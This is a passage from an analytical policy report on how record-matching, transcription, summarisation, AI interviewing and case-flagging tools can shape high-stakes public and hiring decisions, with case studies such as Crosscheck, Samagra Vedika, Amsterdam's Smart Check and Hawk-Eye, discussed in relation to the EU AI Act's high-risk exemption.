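The Interstate Crosscheck Program compared the voter rolls of participating US states to find people with more than one registration. It used simple software, not AI, to look for records with the same first name, surname and date of birth. In 2012 it processed more than 45 million records and flagged over a million.

Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, obtained the list of 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. The list also showed whether the last four digits of the two social security numbers agreed, which would happen by chance for only one in 10,000 pairs of different people. At least one number was missing for 65% of the pairs, so an official could not have checked those matches this way. Among the 34,900 pairs with both numbers, the digits agreed in 25,987 and differed in 8,913, so about a quarter of the matches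 that could be checked joined two different people.

The other three quarters were correct, but acting on them could still do harm. Indiana told its officials to cancel a registration if another state had a newer one with the same name and birth date, presumably because people leave an old registration behind when they move. But states record registration dates differently, and some people move back.

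Among the 25,987 pairs of voter registrations that almost certainly belonged to the same person, Goel and colleagues found only seven in which both registrations had a recorded vote in 2012. In 2,542 pairs, the person had voted only under the older registration. Cancelling the older registration would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for every double vote it prevented.

This is an estimate of what the rule would have done, not a count of voters turned away. It is based on very few double votes and one state's list, but even with ten times as many double votes, the ratio would be about 36 to one. The software checked whether two records looked alike, and most of the pairs it matched did belong to the same person. Most of the harm would have come from treating a match as evidence about which registration the voter still used.

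### Samagra Vedika

Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana, uses machine learning to link records about the same person from as many as 30 government databases. The state began using it in its food subsidy scheme in 2016. Families who own a car cannot receive a food security card, so a family wrongly linked to a vehicle record can lose its subsidised rice.

This happened to Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). The system had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but they rejected her application. A charity helped her trace the car's real owner. The officials then admitted the error but refused her again, this time because they said her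 family earned too much, which the investigation found was untrue.

It is hard to tell how common such errors were. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Some of the cancellations must predate the system. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. By July the state had processed 205,734 verification requests and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%.

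The Pulitzer Center treats this as a minimum for wrongful cancellations. It covers only people who asked for verification, and faulty source data can also cause wrongful cancellations, so it is not an error rate for the matching. The state government had said that wrong links to houses and vehicles occurred in under 5% of cases and that it had corrected most of them. It also argued that the old system of home visits had been opaque and corrupt.

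Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the state and the vendor have not released the code. Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit a related product from the same company by feeding it invented records, but could not finish because the software cost too much. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that Telangana was using the same technology to issue new cards in January 2024.

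In the EU, Samagra Vedika as a whole would almost certainly be high-risk and fall outside the exemption, because it assesses people's eligibility for benefits and builds profiles of their economic situation. But the legislators list "linking" among the preparatory tasks, and the error in Bee's case was in linking records. Once the system had wrongly linked her husband to a car, the eligibility rule applied automatically.

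This kind of harm can occur without machine learning. According to The Reporters' Collective, thousands of living people in the state of Haryana lost their pensions because a family database listed them as dead.

### When clerical tools do little harm

People also make clerical errors, and software can reduce them. In the 2004 US presidential election, Charles Jeter, later a state representative in North Carolina, appeared to have voted in two states because a poll manager's mistake led his mother to sign next to his old registration in South Carolina. Goel and colleagues compared poll books from 47 Philadelphia precincts with the electronic records that staff had created by scanning bar codes in the books. About 1% of the registrations without a vote in the poll book had one in the electronic file. The researchers expected more errors where staff type in the records by hand, and fewer where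 voters sign in electronically. They calculated that an error rate of 1.3% could explain nearly all the apparent double votes in the country.

Better extraction has a similar benefit. An employer that replaced the commercial CV parser with the best system in the Alibaba test would cut the share of fields lost from about 25% to 4%. If the old parser sometimes caused applicants to miss out on an interview, the new one would influence decisions too, mostly for the better.

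Many errors in these tasks also cause no lasting damage. An acknowledgement email that gets an applicant's name wrong is embarrassing but does not affect her chances. A scheduling tool that confuses two time zones may make an applicant miss an interview, but both sides will notice and can arrange another. A primary school application in the secondary school pile stands out as soon as someone looks at the child's age.

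In each of these cases somebody notices the error in time to correct it, which often matters more than the tool's accuracy. A duplicate detector that is wrong five times out of six does little harm if a clerk checks every match before anything happens to the claimant. But a CV database in which 94% of the listed skills are correct can keep people from getting jobs, because neither the recruiter nor the applicant sees what is missing.

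## Interviewing, transcribing, summarising and editing

Much of the evidence in high-stakes decisions is what people said. Software may transcribe, translate or shorten it, or correct its grammar, before a decision-maker reads it. Errors in the resulting text are harder to spot than a wrong database entry because they appear in ordinary sentences.

### How a statement can change

Suppose an asylum applicant says: "Soldiers came to our house, I think in March. I was at work. My mother told me they asked for me by name. Later they took my brother, but he came home after two days." Text tools can change this evidence in six ways:

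- Wrong words: the transcript has "May" instead of "March", which contradicts the date on his application form.
- Invented passages: the summary adds that the soldiers threatened to kill him. This may help him until somebody asks about the threat and he denies it.
- Omissions: the summary leaves out that the soldiers asked for him by name, which is the best evidence that he is personally in danger.
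- Changed emphasis: the summary opens with the brother's release, so the army's conduct seems mild.
- Changed order: the brother's arrest now comes before the soldiers' visit, and the caseworker wonders why the applicant still went to work.
- Lost uncertainty: "I think" and "my mother told me" disappear. He now seems to have given a definite date and to have seen the soldiers himself. If he later says that it might have been April, or that he was out, he appears to have changed his story.

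Transcription tools mostly cause the first three changes, while a summary can contain all six. Editing tools can also remove expressions of uncertainty, because phrases like "I think" are easy to cut from a wordy sentence.

### Errors in transcripts

Speech recognition software identifies the sounds in a recording and then infers the most likely sequence of words, as Jabarian and Henkel (2025) explain in *Voice AI in Firms*. When noise or an unfamiliar accent makes the sounds unclear, the software relies more on which words usually occur together. Its mistakes therefore tend to produce plausible sentences, which a reader has no reason to question.

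British doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found these errors. Twenty-seven of the tools are in use, and the regulator treats none as a medical device. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) adds that patients often notice the errors. They can only do so if they see their own records.

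Guillaud also cites Charlotte Blease, an expert on AI in healthcare at Uppsala University, who thinks errors are more likely when several people take part, when the patient's history is complex or when the patient speaks limited English. Asylum interviews often have all of these features. Blease's list does not give error rates for different groups. An overall error rate can easily hide a gap between groups. If a court's software garbles 2% of the important answers from native speakers and 10% of those from other witnesses, and one answer in ten comes from the second group, the overall rate is only 2.8%.

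Social workers use similar tools. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that their use is "impacting the integrity of written documents" and poses significant risks for family justice. Family courts rely on such documents when they decide whether a child can stay with their parents. A social worker who reads the notes on the day of the visit can correct them from memory, but by the hearing, months later, she may remember the conversation mainly through the notes.

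Evidence from clinics and social work shows that errors enter official records, but not how many decisions those errors change. Some certainly change none, because a pharmacist or a lawyer catches them.

The European Commission's draft guidelines place speech-to-text software for court hearings outside the high-risk use altogether, even though transcription errors may affect people's rights. Annex III covers AI that helps a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. Writing down what a witness said is arguably none of these. The provider of an asylum transcription tool needs the exemption, so it must document its reasons and register the system, which the provider of a court tool need not do.

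That reading of the list is reasonable, but it does not match where the risk lies. A transcript that changes "I did not see him" to "I did see him" may do little harm at trial, because the judge heard the witness. It can do much more harm on appeal, when other judges have only the transcript. A court can largely solve this problem by keeping the recording, so anyone who disputes a sentence can listen to it.

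### What summaries leave out

If a claim in a summary looks wrong, a caseworker can search the transcript for it. But she has to compare the summary with the whole transcript to find an omission, which is the work the summary is meant to save her. She also can't tell from a fluent summary that she needs to do this, because the sentences still fit together when a fact is left out.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, published in January 2026, examines a tool used at a group of hospitals to summarise patient records. It finds that missing information is still the main weakness of such tools. Missing information is also harder to detect than invented information. Only a few physicians checked the summaries, and some omissions may have occurred because the tool could not process all the notes at once.

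Readers of AI summaries do not always go back to the source. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answering questions about patients' records could use an AI summary, and they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They did so for 83% of questions about heart procedures but only 28% of those about reasons not to prescribe a certain type of blood pressure drug, so they did not use the summary indiscriminately. Those who used it more also finished faster.

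Inventions are easier to find, but they still occur. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2025 BBC study in which chatbots answered questions about the news. About one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles were altered or made up. Summarising a transcript supplied to the model is an easier task, so this rate may not apply to it. An office can also catch false quotations easily with a simple program that checks whether the quoted words appear in the source.

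People leave things out as well. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of 70 simulated patient records without knowing whether a colleague or GPT-4, a model from 2023, had written them. They rated their colleagues' summaries slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's. But the two were about equally accurate, and GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information. Where caseworkers now rely on their own hurried notes, an AI summary could therefore alert them to more of the relevant facts, and any decisions that changed as a result would probably improve.

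Some offices have published no figures, so it is hard to know whether that happens there. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service now attaches an AI summary to every case in which it might bar somebody from working with children or vulnerable adults. The service handles about 1,200 such cases a month and has not published an accuracy figure. If only 1% of the summaries left out a decisive fact, about twelve cases a month would be affected, and some people might unfairly lose their careers or keep working with children when they should not.

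### Care records of men and women

AI models can also summarise two records differently when the records differ only in the person's gender. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with social workers' notes on 617 older people in London. For each note, Rickman created a second version with only the gender swapped. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

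The results depended heavily on the model. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma, released the same year, used words for physical health about 5% more often for men, and those for mental health about 8% more often. It used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. In one pair of summaries based on the same notes, Gemma wrote that the man had "a complex medical history" and described the woman as a lady living alone in a town house. In another pair, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man, but called them "subsequent health complications" for the woman.

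Most of these differences came from omissions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that was not in the notes. Anyone who checked Gemma's summaries for false statements would therefore have found very few and missed the bias. It is visible only when a summary is compared with one of the same notes with the gender changed.

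Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a manager who reads that a man has complex needs might give him more help or give it sooner. Rickman expects face-to-face assessments to reduce this effect but not remove it. The study measured words rather than hours of care, so it did not test whether the care itself would change. Rickman also used short notes of at most 500 words, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma means that an office choosing a tool can infer little about one model from a reassuring test of another.

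### Can a summary be neutral?

The European Commission would let providers claim the exemption for tools that transcribe or translate asylum interviews or produce "neutral summaries" of them. A transcription tool linked to software that scores an applicant's credibility would probably not qualify, because the Commission judges combined systems as a whole.

In one sense no summary is neutral, because the software has to treat some statements as more relevant than others. A summary of a fifty-page interview leaves out most of it, and a good one keeps what matters for the claim. For example, it should keep the detail that soldiers asked for the applicant by name, because an asylum decision depends partly on whether he is personally at risk. The Commission considers that software goes beyond a narrow procedural task when it labels material as useful or less useful. Summarising software makes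 a similar distinction when it chooses what to include, although it doesn't show any labels.

According to EIN, a British immigration law information service, a legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools distinguishes these tools, which "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", from tools that index or organise the source. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English increases the risk of misinterpretation. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, repeats the Home Office's position that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim, but the tool can still influence the decision.

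The Commission may mean something more modest by "neutral", namely that the summary does not evaluate the applicant or favour an outcome. An authority could check this if the provider had to meet requirements such as these:

- Every sentence refers to the passage in the transcript that supports it.
- The provider publishes a list of the kinds of fact that a summary must include, such as dates, threats, injuries and reasons for fearing return. Leaving one out counts as an error.
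- The summary preserves the applicant's doubts and the way he came to know each fact.
- It keeps the order of events as he told them.
- Changing a detail that is irrelevant to the claim does not change the rest of the summary.
- The summary omits facts that help the applicant no more often than facts that hurt him.

The summaries in the British pilot did not meet the first of these requirements. The Home Office left out references to the transcript to keep the tool technically simple, and some caseworkers told the ministry that this was why they saved little time. The search tool did provide references.

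Even a summary that met all six requirements could affect outcomes unevenly. Suppose an interview contains ten facts that support an applicant's claim and ten that count against it, and the summary leaves out two of each. The applicant has to substantiate the claim. If he needs nine of the ten supporting facts to do so, the balanced summary leads to a refusal unless the caseworker notices the gap. A summary's neutrality therefore does not show that it has no influence.

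A safer tool would copy the relevant passages word for word and give their page numbers. It would still have to choose which passages to copy, but it could not invent anything or turn "I think in March" into "in March".

### Editing a finished decision

The European Commission regards proofreading a judgment as improving the result of completed human work. This example is more convincing than that of the neutral summary, because the judge has already decided, knows what she meant, and can see every change in her word processor, while a caseworker who receives a summary has none of these advantages.

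Editing can still matter to people who read the judgment later. Suppose a judge writes that a witness "may have been mistaken" and the software shortens this to "was mistaken". The outcome stays the same, but the finding is now stronger. A higher court may find it harder to overturn, or may overturn it because the evidence does not support such a firm statement. The risk is greater if the judge uses the tool on an unfinished draft while she is still making up her mind.

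### Do altered texts change decisions?

An altered text influences a decision only if somebody decides differently after reading it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment that tested this directly for shopping decisions. Researchers showed 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, although the university describes it as a 32% increase.

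For the experiment, the researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. The published paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports that the models changed the tone in 26% of cases on average, but most of these changes were smaller than those in the experiment. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports that four models completely reversed the tone of 1.6% to 4% of product reviews. If each reversal had the effect found in the experiment, reversals alone would change roughly one purchase in a hundred.

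The estimate is rough and concerns hypothetical purchases and models that were already old in 2025, such as GPT-3.5. But in an asylum system that decides tens of thousands of cases, changing even one decision in a hundred would affect hundreds of cases.

The earlier version also covers 1,000 news interviews, which resemble asylum interviews more closely. Fewer than 1% of the summaries were complete reversals, but 9% to 13% turned a negative interview into a neutral summary. The same change in a summary of an asylum interview might make persecution sound milder than the applicant described it, even if every fact was correct. Or it might only remove emotional language that an experienced caseworker would ignore anyway. Alessa and colleagues did not test which happens.

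Summaries can also shift opinions. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read about historical events either in a chatbot's summary or on Wikipedia. Those who read the chatbot's summary ended up with slightly more liberal views. Karell, one of the researchers, was surprised to find any effect and suggests it occurred because the events were unfamiliar. Caseworkers are also unfamiliar with an applicant's life before they read the file. However, they are trained to assess evidence, and the experiment measured opinions rather than decisions.

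The Home Office pilots involved real caseworkers and claims. The summary pilot ran in two eight-week phases. 60 caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without it in each. The search pilot compared 270 cases handled with the tool to 214 handled without it.

Similar quality review results do not show that outcomes stayed the same. In a borderline case, a well-reasoned grant and a well-reasoned refusal may both pass review, so a tool could change many outcomes without changing the review results. The ministry also compared outcomes and found no significant difference for the most common nationality in the summary pilot and similar patterns in the search pilot. But the number of cases was small, and the ministry does not report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random.

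The interviewed caseworkers thought the summaries had not influenced them, but their impression cannot fill this gap. They could have noticed a misleading sentence, but they could not report being influenced by the omission of a fact they never learned. Survey respondents were less confident. Six of the 26 users (23%) did not fully trust the summaries, and only eleven (42%) thought they contained the right amount of information.

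### AI job interviewers

Much stronger evidence comes from AI interviewing, which goes further than transcription or summarising. An AI interviewer asks the questions, including follow-ups, so its provider would struggle to call the task narrow. But people can still do all the evaluation, which makes AI interviewing a good test of whether collecting information differently changes outcomes.

Jabarian and Henkel carried out such a test in 2025 with a recruitment firm in the Philippines that hires customer service staff. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to one of three groups. An AI voice agent conducted the phone interviews in the first group (40,103 applications), human recruiters conducted them in the second (13,557), and applicants in the third could choose between the two.

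The AI agent and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covers up to 14 topics, and could adapt their follow-up questions. All applicants who completed the interview then took a test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter studied the interview and test results before deciding whether to offer the applicant a job.

| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
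|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Were still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Applicants with an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to receive an offer, a difference of about one percentage point, or about 400 additional offers in the AI group. Allowing for chance, the true difference probably lies between 0.5 and 1.6 points. The Home Office pilots could not have detected an effect of this size. Only 15% of the recruiters surveyed predicted that the AI interviews would lead to more offers, and 36% predicted fewer.

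Differences in the interviews may explain the additional job offers. The AI agent covered 6.8 topics on average and the recruiters 5.5, and it covered ten or more topics twice as often. Applicants interviewed by the AI also had more exchanges and asked fewer questions, both of which tend to go with job offers. Their test results do not explain the additional offers, since they did about equally well on the analytical test and slightly worse on the language test. Jabarian argues in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that the AI interviews drew out information that predicts who will suit the job.

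The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of having AI collect the information. Recruiters in the human group evaluated applicants they had interviewed themselves, while those in the AI group evaluated people they had never spoken to. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. Some of the effect may therefore come from recruiters judging a recording more generously than their own conversation. They gave the AI interviews higher scores, 2.01 compared with 1.90 on a three-point scale, but gave those scores less weight in their decisions and relied more on the language test. A further group, in which one recruiter conducted the interview and another evaluated the recording, would have separated the two explanations.

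The additional hires do not seem to have been worse, which suggests that recruiters were not merely being more generous. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group and 57% of the human group were still employed after a month. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also find no decline in the productivity of those hired. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study, but the researchers had registered their plans in advance and the firm played no part in the analysis.

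The AI agent had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to it. Some of these applicants might have got the job if a person had interviewed them, even though the offer rate was higher for the group as a whole. Zhao and Wei also warn that an interview can reward a style of communication that has nothing to do with the job. This is less of a worry in customer service, where most of the work is talking to people, than it would be in accounting.

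The experiment shows that a system can change outcomes even when it scores no one and people make every decision. How far this applies to asylum is uncertain, because a 10 to 20 minute job interview about work experience is much simpler than an interview about persecution. It would also be harder to tell whether changes in asylum decisions were improvements. The recruitment firm could see after a month whether its new employees had stayed, but an asylum office rarely finds out what happened to the people it refused.

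## Flagging cases and deviations for a second look

Some AI tools affect only how much attention a case gets, not the evidence in it. A selection flag marks a case for scrutiny before anyone decides it, such as a benefit claim for an investigator to check. It changes outcomes through what that scrutiny finds. A deviation flag marks a finished decision as unusual. It can lead someone to reopen the decision or bring it closer to earlier ones, and officials who expect a check may decide differently from the start.

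### How selection alone can double the sanction rate

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people claim a benefit, and 5% of the claims in each group contain an error. A system randomly flags 20% of the claims from group A and 10% of those from group B. Investigators check every flagged claim, never make a mistake and penalize every error they find.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 | 500 |
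| Flagged claims | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Sanctions | 100 (1% of the group) | 50 (0.5% of the group) |
| Flagged claims without an error | 1,900 | 950 |
| Errors that nobody finds | 400 | 450 |

The flag has doubled group A's sanction rate, although the two groups behave identically and the investigators misjudged nobody. Everyone sanctioned had made an error, so an appeal would not reveal the problem, which is visible only when someone compares the groups.

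Even then, the office will miss the imbalance if it compares only the share of flags that are correct, because that share is 5% in both groups. The imbalance can also grow if the office trains its next model on these results and treats unflagged claims as correct. Group A will then have twice as many recorded errors, and the model may learn that group A is riskier.

Real flags are rarely random. A higher flag rate for group A may be justified if its members actually make more errors. A person's chance of a justified sanction depends on whether the claim contains an error, whether the system flags it, and whether the investigator finds the error. Human review can only affect the last of these. A careful reviewer can dismiss a wrong flag but can't find errors in claims that never reach her.

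### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2023 Amsterdam tested a machine-learning model called Smart Check on real welfare applications. Normally a caseworker screens each application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. The city designed Smart Check to take over this first screening, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers deliberately left out gender, nationality and age.

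On paper, staff made every decision about a flagged application. According to the city's own description in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it and gave advice, and an employee of a different department made the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

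But an investigation burdens the applicant whatever its result. Officials can demand her bank records, summon her and in some cases visit her home unannounced, and her payments may arrive late. More than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. A flag can therefore harm an honest applicant even if the final decision is correct.

The city tested the model for bias before using it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original version, which show how much depends on the choice of measure:

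| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right, but non-Dutch applicants were also about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city chose to equalise the rate of wrong flags, which is sensible if the main concern is the burden on innocent people. It reweighted the groups in the training data, and the gap between nationalities almost disappeared in tests. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

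Neither result held up in the pilot. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants. The model also flagged more people for investigation than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at picking out those who should be investigated. The city ended the project in November 2023, after nearly 1,600 applications.

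Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for a flag was too low, because problems were far more common in the model's training data than in real life. More than half of the cases in that data deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

Smart Check probably changed some final decisions, because investigators find more errors in total if they examine more applications and about the same share contain errors. But the analysis covers flags, not final decisions, so it does not show how many applicants lost money they would otherwise have received. The city also could not compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced their screening.

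A system like Smart Check could not use the AI Act's exemption, because it uses personal data to assess whether an applicant's claim is likely to be wrong, which is profiling. Many other tools that select people for scrutiny also profile them, so they could not use the exemption either, however small their role in the final decision. Flagging forms with empty fields or selecting people at random isn't profiling, because neither method evaluates anyone.

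### Facial recognition as an "investigative lead"

Police officers can use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown offender with a database of photographs. Some forces call the result an "investigative lead", meaning that officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. The lead determines whom the police investigate, and some of the evidence they then collect may depend on it, even though the phrase makes the search sound preparatory.

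Suppose a shop camera films a thief whose photograph is not in the database. The software returns a photograph of a man who looks like him. An officer shows it to the shop assistant among five others, and she picks it out. Her choice doesn't independently confirm the match, because the software selected the man for his resemblance to the thief and she recognised the same resemblance. Phone records that place him in another city would be a much better check, if an officer looks for them.

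A lead can also help innocent people by directing the police away from the wrong suspect. What officers do after the search largely determines which effect is more common.

The bar on profiling does not clearly cover such a tool, since identifying someone is different from evaluating them. However, Annex III lists remote biometric identification, and a provider would struggle to show that the search meets a condition for the exemption. The name of a possible suspect goes beyond the general information that the European Commission accepts as preparation.

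### Reopening finished work

Flagging a decision as a deviation can change it only if somebody looks at it again. The best evidence on how people react when software comments on their finished assessments comes from scientific reviewing. ICLR, a large AI conference, has about four reviewers assess and score each submitted paper. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the nearly 45,000 reviews for the 2025 conference (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025).

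About half of the reviews were selected for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, could send comments on vague criticism, misunderstandings or rude remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments, which played no part in deciding which papers to accept.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The difference is large, although the groups were not perfectly comparable because the system left out 2,692 selected reviews in which it found nothing to criticise. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

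The effect on scores and acceptances was much smaller. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed a score, compared with 7.5% in the control group, and average scores moved by about the same amount in both. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none.

This difference of 1.5 percentage points could be due to chance or to a real effect. Given the number of papers, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to roughly 3.3 points. The AI interviewers in the Philippine recruitment experiment raised the rate of job offers by one point, and this trial could easily fail to detect an effect of that size.

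A deviation flag would probably change more outcomes than these comments did. The flag concerns the result itself, whereas the ICLR system was not given the scores and was not meant to suggest that a reviewer had reached the wrong result. Officials may also find a flag harder to ignore than reviewers found the comments, particularly if a superior can see it.

### Past decisions as the standard

A deviation flag measures how unusual a decision is, not how wrong it is. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* (Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making) describes a typical detector, which uses a neural network trained on 460,486 Chinese judgments to predict the sentence in a criminal case. It flags sentences that are far from the prediction, so the consensus among past sentences becomes the standard for new ones. Legal experts examined two of the flagged cases, too few to estimate how often an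 unusual sentence is wrong.

If the consensus is mistaken, the detector will flag the decisions that avoid the mistake. Suppose an asylum office has relied on an outdated report for years and granted only 20 of every 100 claims from one region, although 40 deserved protection. A caseworker who reads newer reports grants 40. The system flags 20 of her grants, all of them correct, while a colleague who still grants only 20 receives no flags. If she lowers her rate to 20 in response, her later decisions enter the data, and next year's model is trained on even more cases that make 20% look normal.

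An office can weaken this pull by removing decisions that a court has overturned and by starting a new comparison when the law or the situation in a country changes. It can also ask reviewers to judge the case before they learn how earlier cases ended. None of these measures helps if nobody has noticed that the old practice was wrong.

### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Officials may also decide differently in cases that no system flags, because they know that a system could flag them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied this in professional tennis. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge an official's call that a ball had landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball bounced, then settles the challenge on a stadium screen.

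Hawk-Eye recorded bounces at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure errors in the officials' original calls with and without the threat of correction. They compared 109 matches in which players could not challenge calls with 589 in which they could.

With challenges, officials became more inclined to call close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher than the roughly 25% without challenges. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower.

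Officials seem to have preferred wrong "in" calls, probably because wrong "out" calls are more awkward to correct. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too.

The officials did not become less accurate overall, as they might have by relying on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes. For balls within 10 cm of the line, the overall error rate was slightly lower when challenges were allowed, though the difference could be due to chance. Challenges corrected only about a third of the wrong "in" calls and a fifth of the wrong "out" calls in this range. The change in the officials' habits could affect any close call, including unchallenged ones.

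Counting only the corrections would therefore give a poor estimate of the system's effect. Without challenges, officials made 13.9 errors per 100 calls within 10 cm of the line. If they had kept making the same errors, the corrections would have left 10.2. Only 9.0 remained, because officials' initial calls also changed.

These results are less certain than those of a randomised trial. Tournaments did not introduce challenges at random, and the fall in wrong "out" calls, on its own, could be due to chance. The contrast between the two sides of the line is less likely to be due to chance. But it shrinks by about 30% when the researchers compare only events held under both sets of rules, and it could then be due to chance too.

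Within a match, officials also called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye had publicly reversed a wrong "out" call. Almog and colleagues describe new research on baseball, which introduced a similar challenge system in 2026. Baseball umpires also seem to adjust their decisions to the risk of a challenge.

In tennis, Hawk-Eye is almost always right about a question with a definite answer, and a whole stadium sees the result. In a government office, a caseworker can reasonably argue that an unusual decision was correct, so she may take a flag less seriously than an umpire would. Or she may fear it more, if it affects her career.

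The temptation to avoid whichever decision is more trouble to defend probably carries over. If a system mostly flags grants of asylum, a caseworker can avoid questions by refusing a borderline claim, because the refusal is unlikely to be flagged.

### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

The Diplomat (2019) reported that some Chinese courts were trying to develop a function that would warn when a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), which draws on fieldwork and documents, reports that warnings now appear while the judgment is still a draft, and that some systems propose a correction. It also reports that a judge who wants to depart from earlier rulings must first justify this to the court's leadership.

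All three effects can occur here. The judge has to reconsider her draft and compare it with earlier rulings, and she can avoid the procedure by writing the expected judgment from the start. According to Luo, the warnings discourage nuanced reasoning. Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官* (The Judge Under Watch), similarly argues that digital supervision makes judges visible to their supervisors at every stage and can easily lead to uniformity in form only.

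China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* reports that a guideline from China's top court requires judges to always make the rulings themselves but allows supervisors to use the results of AI systems as a reference. A judge can therefore face pressure from supervisors who receive the warning, even if she does not particularly trust the software.

Luo gives no figures on how many judgments change, or whether the changed ones are better or worse. Changed judgments would be hard to count even with full access to court records, because a judge who conforms in advance triggers no warning and leaves no earlier draft.

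*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (European Chinese Law Research Hub, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from fieldwork on a stronger tool, software that recommends sentences to Chinese prosecutors. The software appears to make sentencing more consistent, but prosecutors who have seen the recommended number find it very hard to depart from, even when the case calls for a different sentence. A warning that includes a proposed correction might well have the same effect.

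### Audits, drafts and border alerts

The Chinese warnings would not meet the AI Act's condition for deviation checks because they arrive while the judgment is still a draft. The European Commission gives two examples of checks that could meet that condition, and they differ in how directly they can affect people.

The European Commission describes a system that audits past hiring decisions by searching anonymised CV scores, interview notes and hiring outcomes for bias or inconsistency. The system plays no part in current recruitment, and its findings cannot be used to reopen a rejection because the data do not identify the applicants. The audit can affect later applicants only if the company changes its hiring practice in response.

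The other is an audit of completed eligibility checks in a public administration. The system must not propose outcomes in live cases or evaluate staff, but an official may use the comparison to re-examine a particular decision and the evidence behind it. This check can change the outcome for an identifiable claimant, which makes it harder to call minor but also more useful to someone the office has wrongly refused.

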